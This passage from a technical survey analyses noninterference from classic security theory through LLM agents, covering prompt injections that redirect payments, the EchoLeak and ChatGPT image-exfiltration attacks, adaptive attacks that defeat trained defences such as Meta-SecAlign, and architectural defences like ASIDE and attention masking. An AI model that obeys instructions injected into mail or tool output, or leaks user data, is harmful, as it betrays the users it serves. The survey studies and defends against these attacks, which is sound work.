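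Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback always preserves noninterference. They also found ways to make feedback safe. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, describe two: adding a delay component to the path by which secret messages return, or having at least three parts in every loop. With either change to McCullough's example, the secret message can be in the added component while both original parts report "nothing to cancel".

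A delay wouldn't help with the scrambler, which waits for `h` before it publishes anything. The theorem doesn't apply to the scrambler anyway, because Zakinthinos and Lee's definition also protects the fact that a secret input has arrived, and every bit the scrambler publishes reveals that one has.

### Conditions that survive feedback

McCullough's own solution was a stricter condition called restrictiveness. Suppose a system receives a burst of inputs at any point in a run and then continues without further secret inputs. If only the secret inputs in the burst change, the system must still be able to produce the same public outputs, and it may adjust its secret outputs only after the burst.

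The scrambler fails restrictiveness because it can't change `k` after showing it. Suppose it shows `k = 0`, reads `h = 0` and publishes 0. If we change `h` to 1, it has to publish 1. Generalized noninterference, in the form McLean uses, allows us to pick another run in which `k` was 1 from the start. Restrictiveness doesn't, because that would change what happened before `h` was read.

This limit lets the condition hold even when the parts feed back into each other. When one part adjusts its secret outputs, some of them may reach another part as changed secret inputs. That part then adjusts its own outputs, which may return to the first. If every adjustment comes after the change that caused it, we can build the new run from beginning to end without revising any earlier step.

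Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, turns this idea into a general lemma about merging runs of the parts, which works like closing a zipper. The lemma covers three situations:

- If neither part's adjustments reach the other, the runs merge directly. This happens when the parts aren't connected, or when the security condition doesn't allow adjustments to the messages they exchange.
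- If adjustments travel in only one direction, the receiving part must be able to take an extra secret message at any point without losing any possible public behaviour.
- If adjustments travel in both directions, both parts must be able to do this. In addition, when an extra message arrives just before certain public events, any adjustments made before the event must stay inside the part. Otherwise, the two parts could keep correcting each other without ever reaching the event.

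Mantel uses the lemma to re-prove many earlier results. Mantel also uses it to find a condition weaker than forward correctability, an earlier condition, that still holds for the whole system however the parts that satisfy it are connected. Some had thought that forward correctability could not be weakened without losing this property.

The results also cover some unknown code. Mantel points out that a program with no publicly visible events trivially satisfies most of these conditions. An untrusted program of this kind can therefore be connected to the secret side of a system without verification, provided the system satisfies a condition that is preserved when systems are connected. (For some conditions, the program must also accept any input at any time.) The scrambler's helper was such a program, so the leak can be prevented by holding the scrambler to a stricter condition. This complements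 the proofs for modules with gaps, which limit what the unknown code can access.

### When one part goes quiet

The type checker in the last section ignores whether a program finishes. For programs that print while they run, the corresponding guarantee is progress-insensitive noninterference, which means a secret may affect whether public output continues, but not what comes next if it does. Progress-sensitive noninterference forbids both. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld list six practical tools that enforce the progress-insensitive version, including Jif for Java and JSFlow for JavaScript.

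They then show that this version can fail when two programs merely run side by side:

```
program A:  read secret
            if secret is even: print(0)

program B:  print(1)
```

Program A satisfies the progress-insensitive condition because it prints either 0 or nothing. Program B satisfies it because it never uses the secret. Suppose the two run in parallel under a fair scheduler, which eventually gives every program a turn. The public output may then be 0 followed by 1 if the secret is even, but it is only 1 if the secret is odd. These outputs differ in their first symbol, which the progress-insensitive condition does not allow.

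An unfair scheduler could avoid the violation by never giving program B a turn when the secret is odd. There would then be no public output, which the condition allows. But a scheduler shouldn't starve a program just to keep a proof valid. Program B satisfies the stronger, progress-sensitive condition, so a single part that meets only the weaker condition can make a system insecure even when the other parts meet the stronger one.

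Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that composition preserves the progress-sensitive condition, with or without fair scheduling. They assume that every part can accept a message at any time, for example by putting it in a queue. The queue matters most when a part's output returns directly to the same part. Without one, the part's own secret messages can keep it busy forever, so it never reaches its next public output.

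Both the content of a message and its arrival can be secret. Rafnsson, Hedin and Sabelfeld note in *Securing interactive programs* (2012) that earlier work assumed every program's input is always ready. Programs that are secure under this assumption can leak whether an input is present. When several programs run concurrently, these leaks can grow until they reveal a whole secret.

### One bit at a time

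People often defend termination-insensitive guarantees by saying that a program leaks at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, show that this is false for programs that print as they go:

```
for i = 0 to largest_number:
    print(i)
    if i == secret: loop forever
```

The last number printed is the secret, but the typing rules accept the program. The outer loop's condition is public, so printing is allowed there. The branch on the secret raises the program-counter label but contains no assignment or print command for the checker to reject.

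Askarov and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only one run can't do much better than this kind of counting. No program that satisfies their condition can reliably leak its secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. If the secret is chosen uniformly at random, a polynomial number of outputs improves the attacker's guess by only a negligible amount. Counting reveals a four-digit PIN after at most 10,000 lines of output, but counting through every 128-bit key at a billion lines per second would take about 10²² years. The result therefore guarantees good protection for cryptographic keys but little for account balances or names, which are much easier to guess.

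Repeated runs remove even the protection for keys. Consider a program that accepts a public number `i`:

```
if bit number i of secret is 1: loop forever
print("done")
```

Each run reveals one bit to an observer who treats a long silence as a 1. An attacker who runs the program once for each position learns a 128-bit key in 128 runs. A single run can't reveal the whole key this way, because the program hangs at the first 1. But the attacker can send the request again, or the surrounding software, such as an agent's harness, may restart the program when it hangs.

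In 2011, Birgisson and Sabelfeld studied security across several runs. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld cite this work when they argue for the progress-sensitive condition, which rejects both of these programs.

### Which guarantees survive which connections

Separability, the strongest condition McLean considers, requires that any secret history can occur with any public history. Connecting separable systems in any of the ways he studies produces another separable system. But separability also rules out a harmless system that copies public events into a secret audit log, because the log depends on those events. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, relax separability by letting secret outputs depend on public events. They call the result the "perfect security property" and prove that composition preserves it, including composition with feedback.

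| Condition | Side by side | One part feeds the other | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | yes | yes | yes |
| Perfect security property | yes | yes | yes |
| Restrictiveness | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalized noninterference | yes | yes | not in general; yes with a delay on returning secret messages, or at least three parts in every loop |
| Progress-insensitive noninterference, fair scheduling | no | no | no |
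| Progress-sensitive noninterference | yes | yes, with a queue between the parts | yes, with a queue between the parts |

A "yes" means that if both parts satisfy the condition, so does the whole, but the condition may still be too weak to protect secrets. For example, McLean shows that all three kinds of connection preserve noninference, which requires only that deleting every secret event from a run leaves another possible run. A system that publishes each secret it receives can satisfy noninference if it sometimes publishes arbitrary values when it has received nothing.

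All the conditions in the table depend only on which outputs are possible, not on how likely they are. A system that publishes a secret bit, but flips it 1% of the time, satisfies generalized noninterference because both outputs are always possible. Zakinthinos and Lee acknowledge that even separability can allow a leak through probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues therefore give a separate definition for programs with random choices, which also rules out leaks through the probabilities of public outputs.

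## What would noninterference say about a language model?

For each prompt, a language model has a probability distribution over outputs, and the harness receives one sample from it. To state noninterference for the model alone, we split the prompt into a trusted part *s* and an untrusted part *u*. In the plumber example, *s* holds the user's request and the address book, and *u* holds the mail. The model's distribution over outputs is then $Y(s,u)$. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) sets up the problem this way, counting tool calls and writes to memory as outputs alongside text.

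Conditions that depend only on which outputs are possible are useless for a language model. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model computes the probability of each next token with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. Unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens, every output is possible after every prompt, so even a model that obeys every stranger would satisfy generalized noninterference.

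So the definition has to compare probabilities. Probabilistic noninterference requires that inputs that look the same to an observer produce the same distribution over what the observer sees.

### If nothing may change

The strictest version for a language model lets the untrusted text change nothing at all:

$$\text{for all } s, u, u':\quad Y(s,u) = Y(s,u')$$

Suppose one mail says that dinner has moved to Friday and another says that the boiler is leaking. This property requires the model to be exactly as likely to output "Your boiler is leaking" after either mail. No useful summariser can meet that requirement, though a model that always gives the same reply does. Pant and colleagues likewise object that forbidding all influence would rule out ordinary question answering.

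The strict property still suits calls that don't need the mail. The harness can guarantee it for these calls, with any model, by leaving the mail out of the prompt.

### If only the text may change

The obvious repair is to protect the control output and leave the rest alone. Let $Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s,u)$ be the distribution of the control output, which we get by adding up the probabilities of all outputs that contain the same tool call. The control-only property is

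$$\text{for all } s, u, u':\quad Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s,u) = Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s,u')$$

The summary is now allowed to depend on the mail, but the payment is not. To apply this rule, we need an output format that lets a program distinguish control from content. For example, the model might fill in two fields, `summary` and `tool_call`, and the harness would display the first and execute the second.

Which is which depends on what the surrounding software does with each field, not on the format alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS and traces the leak to an invisible image. The image's web address contained the user's data, and displaying the image sent the address to the attacker's server. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) recounts a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, which began with an email.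 In both cases the reply was meant for the user to read, but it also caused a network request. A harness that relies on the control-only property must therefore show the summary as plain text or count every link in it as control.

The control-only property is too strict for some applications. Pant and colleagues treat everything a user types as untrusted and count refusing a request as control, so a chatbot with this property would have to refuse requests for a cake recipe exactly as often as requests for bomb instructions.

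### If control may depend on meaning

Pant and colleagues propose a weaker property, Semantic-Faithful Control. Write $u \equiv u'$ if two untrusted texts express the same content, as far as it matters for the task. The property is

$$\text{for all } s, u, u':\quad u \equiv u' \;\Longrightarrow\; Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s,u) = Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s,u')$$

Noninterference would let control depend on what a text means, but not on how somebody has encoded it. On Pant and colleagues' narrowest reading of "same content", two texts are equivalent if they differ only in features such as look-alike letters, base64 (a way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols) or added strings that mean nothing. Real models fail even on this reading, and Pant and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues, who found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse when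 an attacker adds them to the request.

Their own small experiment shows how the properties come apart. They tried five kinds of prompt injection on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both refused every time. However, the refusals changed in length and wording, which violates the strict property. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a violation of Semantic-Faithful Control, since the decision to refuse stayed the same. (It doesn't establish the property for those prompts either. The models always picked the likeliest token, so the experiment shows one output per prompt and not the probability of refusing.)

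The definition doesn't specify when two texts have the same meaning (≡). If only identical texts do, every model satisfies the property, and if all texts do, it becomes the control-only property. How much the property requires of a model therefore depends almost entirely on how ≡ is defined between these extremes.

Take the narrow reading, where only the encoding may vary, and three ways a model might behave:

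| Behaviour | Strict | Control-only | Semantic-Faithful Control, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary follows the mail, but the payment never does | fails | passes | passes |
| The model pays a stranger whenever a mail asks, in any encoding | fails | fails | passes |
| The model pays a stranger if the mail asks in base64, but not in plain text | fails | fails | fails |

The middle row is a model with no resistance to prompt injection. It passes because a mail that asks for 1,200 euros differs in meaning from a mail about dinner. To rule this model out, ≡ has to treat a mail with an injected instruction as equivalent to the same mail without it. Somebody must then decide which sentences are instructions, which is hard because a sentence like "The plumber has changed banks" is grammatically a statement of fact but can act as an instruction.

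Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to define the relation with a similar property called Judgment Integrity. An addition to the untrusted text is irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give, and irrelevant additions must not change the model's decision. For example, a paper under review may include a sentence saying that leading experts admire it. The sentence doesn't improve the research, so it shouldn't raise the paper's score. This property is sensible, but checking it requires already knowing the correct answer, which is what we use the model to find.

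Sometimes the text doesn't determine the correct answer. Suppose the plumber really has changed banks and sends exactly the message that the stranger sent. If the model pays the new account with probability *p*, it goes wrong with probability *p* when the stranger wrote the message and 1 − *p* when the plumber did. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves more generally that if an agent receives the same information when an action is right and when it is wrong, no policy avoids both errors. The result doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair of cases. A trusted check, such as phoning the plumber, would distinguish the two cases, but no relation between texts can, because the texts are identical.

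### Stating the exceptions

Another approach is to write down what the untrusted text may influence. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define noninterference with permitted leakage. The definition needs an event Bad, such as "the agent orders a payment to the wrong account", and a function *L* that extracts what the policy allows the agent to use from the untrusted text. An attacker's text *u* is compared with a benign text $u_0$ that contains no unauthorized command. The agent satisfies the property if

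$$L(u) = L(u_0) \;\Longrightarrow\; \big|\Pr[\text{Bad} \mid s,u] - \Pr[\text{Bad} \mid s,u_0]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every attacker with realistic computing power, on tasks from a stated distribution.

Suppose *L* sorts each mail into "invoice", "invitation" or "other". The category may then affect the agent's actions, but two mails in the same category must produce a wrong payment with almost the same probability. This policy is usable because what it permits is clear. But if *L* returns the whole mail, only identical texts have the same *L*, so every agent passes. Alpay and Alpay mention the contents of a document as something *L* might permit. For that policy to restrict the agent, *L* has to return the contents without the injected command, which again requires deciding which part is the command.

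*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, makes the exceptions depend on events during the run. It lets verified knowledge reach the protected model, and states noninterference relative to the history of what the system has released. It also lets a value from an untrusted source reach a sensitive action if the user has approved that exact value.

Dongol avoids both *L* and ≡ by comparing the agent with an ideal one. The reference agent follows the same plan, but its model reads untrusted text only as data and never obeys it. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever untrusted text changes what it does, the reference agent could have done the same thing with the same trusted inputs, perhaps after reading some other untrusted text. In Dongol's example, a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whatever the invoice says:

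- An ordinary invoice leads to an ordinary payment, which is acceptable.
- "Change the payee to Mallory" is also acceptable, because whoever wrote the invoice could have named Mallory as the payee in the first place.
- "Also pay Mallory £1000" is a violation, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.
- "Delete Bob's email afterwards" is a violation, because the reference agent never deletes anything for this task.

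Whether paying Mallory violates relative integrity depends on the user's request. If the user had named the payee, as in the plumber example, the reference agent would never pay anybody else, so redirecting the payment would be a violation. Relative integrity allows tasks in which the user lets the mail decide something, while the control-only property forbids them. But relative integrity covers only what the agent does. EchoLeak satisfies it because Copilot places images of that kind in its answers anyway, so Dongol needs a separate property to catch the leaked data.

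### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Exact equality is probably hopeless for a model that reads the mail. Štorek and colleagues point out that any token in a prompt may weakly affect any later one, so changing a single word could move the probability of a payment in the ninth decimal place. We need a way to say that two distributions are close. The usual measure is total variation distance:

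$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

Suppose the assistant behaves as follows, with the same request both times:

| Action | After a harmless mail | After the stranger's mail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the plumber | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Pay the stranger | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Pay nobody | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences add up to 0.76, and the distance is half of that, 0.38. This is also the most that any event's probability can differ between the two mails, and the event that differs this much is "the plumber gets paid". If Bad means paying the stranger, the gap in Alpay and Alpay's definition is only 0.35, because the definition compares the probability of that one event.

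The 0.38 also determines how well somebody who sees only the action can guess which of the two mails arrived. If both were equally likely, the best guesser is wrong with probability ½(1 − 0.38) = 0.31, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. An attacker trying to learn a secret may get many tries. In *Approximate Non-Interference*, Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky work through a case with a distance of 1/12, where an observer can guess correctly about 60% of the time after 9 runs and about 84% after 144. They estimate that halving the distance quadruples the number of runs needed for the same confidence.

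Total variation measures influence, not damage. If the stranger's mail had changed the probabilities to 0.60, 0 and 0.40, the distance would still be 0.38, even though the stranger would get nothing.

A guarantee has to bound the distance for every pair of mails, including the worst one:

$$\sup_{s,\,u,\,u'} \mathrm{TV}\big(Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s,u),\, Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s,u')\big) \le \delta$$

Here sup means the least upper bound over all choices. With δ = 0, this is the control-only property. The table shows that δ is at least 0.38 for this assistant, and other mails might give a larger value. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the corresponding bound for secrets, taking the supremum over every context the agent might meet. They compare the raw bytes that leave the system, so they can count a secret in base64 or in paraphrase without having to define "same meaning". They use the bound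 as a yardstick and don't claim that their own system meets it.

### What a proof about the harness can use

A proof about the harness treats each model call as a black box, so it needs an assumption about the output. Garby and colleagues make the weakest useful one, that each reply is a sample from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. This allows for a model that follows instructions from any stranger, so the harness has to provide all the protection. A later section covers theorems about harnesses that do. Even this assumption can fail, for example if the provider keeps a memory across conversations, because the reply then depends on something outside the conversation.

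The bound δ is a stronger assumption, and a harness can use it directly. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the harness decides what to pay from the control output and trusted data alone. Then replacing the mail changes the probability of any particular payment by at most 0.01 for that call. This follows because later processing can't increase total variation distance, a standard fact that Li and colleagues also use. But if the harness also searches the summary for the word "urgent" before paying, δ no longer limits the mail's effect on payments, because the bound doesn't cover the summary.

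The bound must also hold for every trusted part that the harness might build. By the fifth call, the prompt may contain the results of four earlier calls, and nobody can list all the possible results in advance. A later section covers how the distances add up over several calls.

Since harnesses contain loops, the proof also needs a definition that covers programs that may hang. Garby and colleagues represent such a program by a distribution whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of hanging. Two of these distributions are compatible if some distribution with a total of at most 1 gives every outcome at least as high a probability as both of them do. Their termination-insensitive version of probabilistic noninterference requires distributions to be compatible rather than equal.

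For example, suppose a harness tosses a coin and pays the plumber on heads. On tails, it pays nobody after reading one mail but hangs after reading another. The probabilities of paying the plumber and paying nobody are (0.5, 0.5) after the first mail and (0.5, 0) after the second. The two pairs are compatible because (0.5, 0.5) is at least as large as both. Comparing only the runs that finish would give (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), which differ, so the harness would be rejected even though its only fault is that it sometimes hangs. Garby and colleagues tried that definition and abandoned it.

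Suppose the assistant in the table hangs whenever it would have paid nobody. The probabilities of paying the plumber and the stranger are (0.98, 0) in one case and (0.60, 0.35) in the other. A distribution at least as large as both would have to total at least 0.98 + 0.35 = 1.33, which is more than the maximum of 1. The two are therefore incompatible, and hanging cannot explain the difference between them.

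### Why a test score can't replace the assumption

Researchers usually report how a model does on a set of test attacks. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the unrelated instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data part.

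This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the score is an average over prompts that the researchers chose, while δ is a bound on the worst prompt an attacker can find. Even if a model ignored all 9,160 instructions in the data part, we could only conclude that it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 3,000 prompts drawn in the same way. An attacker can instead try variations until one works.

*AgentSecBench* shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. Alpay and Alpay ran two small Qwen3 models without any defence. When a document told the models to output a particular marker, they did so in none of 16 attacked runs. When a tool's output told them to use a forbidden tool, they complied in 15 of 16. Alpay and Alpay say that runs without violations don't certify noninterference. Their test also looks only for exact strings, so it would miss a paraphrased secret.

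Measuring influence inside the model doesn't establish noninterference either. Štorek and colleagues estimate how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output by making small changes to the numbers that represent its tokens. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant, and that instruction has 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria. This is useful for catching an attack in a prompt that has already arrived, but the guarantee is local to that prompt and doesn't cover future messages.

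Tests can't even refute the property conclusively when outputs are probabilistic. One pair of runs with different outputs is enough to refute it for a deterministic program. But two different samples from a model may come from the same distribution, so a tester has to run each prompt many times and gets strong statistical evidence at best.

Suppose a model ignores every stranger unless their mail contains one particular sequence of twelve words, in which case it always pays the sender. Its average score would be almost perfect, but δ would be close to 1. A proof about the harness can't use the average, because the harness puts whatever mail arrives into the prompt.

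## Can a model keep instructions and data apart inside itself?

If someone could establish that no mail can shift a real model's choice of action by more than a small δ, a harness could rely on that bound. Whether anyone can do so depends on how the model processes its prompt.

### How a stranger's words reach the tool call

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which start by looking up each token in an embedding table that holds one vector (a row of numbers) per token. The model uses the same table for the whole prompt, so the word "pay" gets the same vector in the user's request and in the stranger's mail. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to models, with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model family, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages.

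The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention, an operation that lets a position collect information from itself and from earlier positions. If $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, then position $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j$$

where $V$ is a matrix of learned numbers and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. To get the weights, the model scores how relevant each position is to position $i$ and applies softmax to the scores. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. However low a score is, its weight stays above zero. The rest of the layer usually processes each position separately.

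The model computes the next token's probabilities from the final vector at the last position. That vector draws on every earlier position, including those that hold the mail, whether the next token is a word of the summary or the payee in the tool call.

Harnesses usually show who wrote what with role markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. These markers are tokens too, and Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can type them into an email. A careful harness can block exact copies. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO* that a well-written library stops text in one message from breaking out of its role. But an attacker can still write text that resembles a marker or a system message, and the model may treat it as real.

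### The Inseparability Theorem

Pant and colleagues argue that this design can never be perfectly safe. Under their Inseparability Theorem, no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, the property that rewriting an untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes the control output.

The first part is about provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from. Suppose somebody sees a single vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. As with guessing which mail had arrived, the lowest possible error depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. The error can be zero only if those distributions never overlap. Vectors straight from the embedding table do overlap, since both kinds of text contain words like "the".

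However, a model doesn't have to process each vector in isolation. In later layers, a vector also carries information about its surroundings, including nearby role markers. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of these vectors overlap. To support this assumption, they measured how much the vectors of 300 system prompts differ from those of 300 user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B. The difference, measured as maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.61 at the embedding layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. These measurements can't show that the distributions overlap, because two distributions can have a small discrepancy without overlapping if their values lie close together.

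The second part, control-path exposure, splits the attention sum into a trusted and an untrusted share. Softmax weights are always positive, so the untrusted share enters the computation of the control output in any ordinary transformer. But a value can enter a computation without affecting the result, as in `secret - secret`, which is always zero.

The third part is that training covers only finitely many of the vast number of ways to encode a message, so correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't logically imply correct behaviour on the rest. This is right, and it seriously limits what training and testing can certify. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁷ possible emails of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can try them all.

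Pant and colleagues show that training can't guarantee the same control output for some untested encoding. In the last step, they mistakenly conclude that the outputs do differ, when they may still be the same without a guarantee.

The theorem's conditions don't imply failure, because a model that ignores the untrusted text can meet them. One example is a transformer in which every matrix $V$ is zero, positions affect only the attention scores, and the harness ends each prompt with the same marker. The model has one embedding table, its attention weights on the mail are positive, and its training was finite, so it meets the conditions. But its attention layers output only zeros, so it gives the same distribution of replies after every prompt. It therefore satisfies Semantic-Faithful Control, though it is useless as an assistant.

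Pant and colleagues state extra assumptions that exclude such models, though they say the main theorem doesn't need them. Under these assumptions, they argue, almost every small change to the internal vectors changes the output probabilities. "Almost every" refers to a continuous range of changes, but an attacker chooses from a list of possible texts, all of which could be exceptions. Even if there are no exceptions, a tiny change in the probabilities violates exact equality without helping an attacker steal anything, and the theorem gives no positive lower bound for δ.

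The theorem supports the narrower claim that finitely many examples can't certify the property. It doesn't rule out a proof based on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A type checker, for example, covers infinitely many inputs by reading a program once. But it relies on labelled variables and visible branches, and an ordinary transformer's weights have nothing comparable.

The other measurements don't support the stronger claim either. Both models refused all five injections, which included a fake administrator's override and a role-playing persona. Pant and colleagues also point to "abliteration", in which editing a model's weights to remove a single direction from its internal vectors largely stops it from refusing requests. This suggests that the model represents refusal in the same vectors as everything else, but a stranger who sends mail can't edit the weights.

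### A second impossibility claim

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) make a similar argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. Their Theorem 3.3 covers systems that put instructions and data into one stream of tokens and tell them apart using only the tokens and the model's own computation. In such systems, the theorem states, an attacker can write some text that has a non-zero probability of making the model treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction. According to the proof sketch, for any learned rule that separates commands from data, an attacker who writes the data can find text that the rule misclassifies as a command.

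This assumes that the attacker controls everything the rule depends on. Suppose the harness always puts 200 tokens of instructions first. No email can fool a model that treats only those tokens as instructions, because an email can't change its own position. Bhattarai and Vu answer that position is only a statistical signal, which persuasive text can override. That may well describe the models people have trained, but it doesn't follow from the theorem's premises.

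The phrase "non-zero probability" also makes the conclusion very weak. Every output has some probability after every prompt, so a model might pay a stranger even if no mail arrived. A useful theorem would have to quantify how much an attacker can raise that probability.

Bhattarai and Vu add that they don't expect every deployment to be compromised. They mean that training alone can't provide a deterministic guarantee, which is easier to defend, for the same reason as Pant and colleagues' claim. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the stronger conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and bases it on experiments.

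### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

The usual remedy is to train the model on simulated attacks. Meta-SecAlign, a well-known example, takes ordinary tasks that each have an instruction and some data, and inserts a second instruction into the data. It then trains the model to prefer the answer to the first instruction over the answer to the second. It puts untrusted text in a separate message role so that the model can learn to treat that role differently.

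*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who keep revising an attack based on how the defended system responds. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero. For Meta-SecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, but an automated search raised it to 96%. StruQ, an earlier defence of the same kind, failed in every case tested.

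Results for this kind of training depend heavily on the test. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports attack success rates above 40% against Meta-SecAlign on two question-answering datasets unlike its training data, but at most 2.5% on the SEP dataset of instructions and inputs. In *Heads of Security* (2026), repeating the user's task after the untrusted text cut the attack success rate against an undefended model from 46% to 10%. The figures below, which include results from *CounterSteer* (2026) and *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), are therefore not a ranking of the models, but they show how much a determined attacker matters.

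| Source | Attack | Undefended model | After SecAlign-type training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heads of Security* | Fixed text in a tool's result, 100 cases | 16% | 5% |
| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | Fixed text that demands immediate action | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| *CounterSteer* | Six rounds of automated rewriting | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% |

The newest of these defences is much stronger. Chen and colleagues imagine an ideal model that responds to a text with an injection exactly as the undefended model responds to the same text without it:

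$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid \text{text with injection}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot \mid \text{text without it})$$

Here π is a model's distribution over responses. This is a noninterference condition for particular pairs of texts. The researchers insert the injections themselves during training, so they know which sentences to leave out and can compute the right-hand side and train the model towards it. Meta-SecAlign's training instead kept the model close to the undefended model's response to the text with the injection, which is often the response the attacker wants.

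Chen and colleagues also used harder training examples. For each one, another language model proposed eight versions of the injection in each of 30 rounds and kept the version that worked best. They generated these injections while training an 8-billion-parameter model, then reused them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Attackers given 800 attempts per task on AgentDojo succeeded on 7 of 80 tasks (8.8%). The model's scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

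This is a large improvement, but it gives no upper limit for δ. On the other 73 tasks, one search method failed 800 times, but another might succeed. In a selected set of cases from Nasr and colleagues' study, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human participants together broke every case. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that training on generated attacks leaves models brittle when the attacks cover too few strategies. Chen and colleagues did test attack methods they had not used in training, and these succeeded in 1.8% to 13.3% of cases on the SEP dataset.

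Trained separation also depends on the harness keeping each piece of text in the correct role. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested injections that tell the model to wait for a later event. The released Meta-SecAlign-70B never acted on these injections when they arrived, but in 11.8% of episodes it acted on them later, after a harmless message from the user. By then, the injected text was part of the conversation history and no longer in the role for untrusted data.

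### Marking every token with its source

The harness already tracks where each token came from, so a model doesn't have to infer this from markers. *ASIDE* puts this information into the embeddings by rotating the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaving those of instruction tokens unchanged. It splits each data vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The word "pay" then has different vectors in the request and the mail, and nothing the stranger writes can change which one the mail gets.

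The rotation makes it easy to tell from a token's vector whether the token belongs to the instructions or the data. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier could do so with 100% accuracy at the first layer. In the ordinary version, a classifier could do so reliably only after several layers.

ASIDE also changes behaviour. Zverev and colleagues, who created the earlier test with misplaced instructions, found that no model they tried separated instructions from data reliably, and that neither better prompts nor further training solved the problem. ASIDE raised the score on this test by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B), without any training on attacks. When the researchers gave injected instructions in the data the unrotated vectors, the model carried them out almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself causes much of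 the improvement.

Scoring by word search can overcount how often a model obeys the extra instructions. Each instruction comes with a word that should appear only if the model obeys, but a search can also find that word inside a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate". When Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand, they found that the search had wrongly counted 67 of them as obeying.

But a model can represent where text came from and still act on it. In one test, 47.3% of attacks succeeded against the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50.5% against the ordinary version. ASIDE leaves attention unchanged, so the last position still receives information from the mail, in rotated form. Pant and colleagues list ASIDE as an example of the architectural separation their theorem doesn't cover, but they also point out that even perfect knowledge of positions doesn't imply noninterference,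 and this applies to ASIDE too.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also change attention. They give each token one of four source labels and add to each attention score a learned number that depends on the two tokens' labels. This number is strongly negative when the assistant's tokens attend to outside content. Zhang and colleagues report near-zero success rates for four sets of attacks, and say the model also withstood attackers who had its weights.

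Even so, the added number only weakens the connection. If the number is −5, the outside text's weight relative to other text falls to about 0.7% of what it was, but an attacker can cancel this by finding words that score 5 points higher. A proof would need a limit on both how high such scores can go and what the model does with the information that still gets through.

### Cutting the connection

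A hard mask removes the connection by replacing the forbidden score with −∞ before softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, masking the third position gives weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

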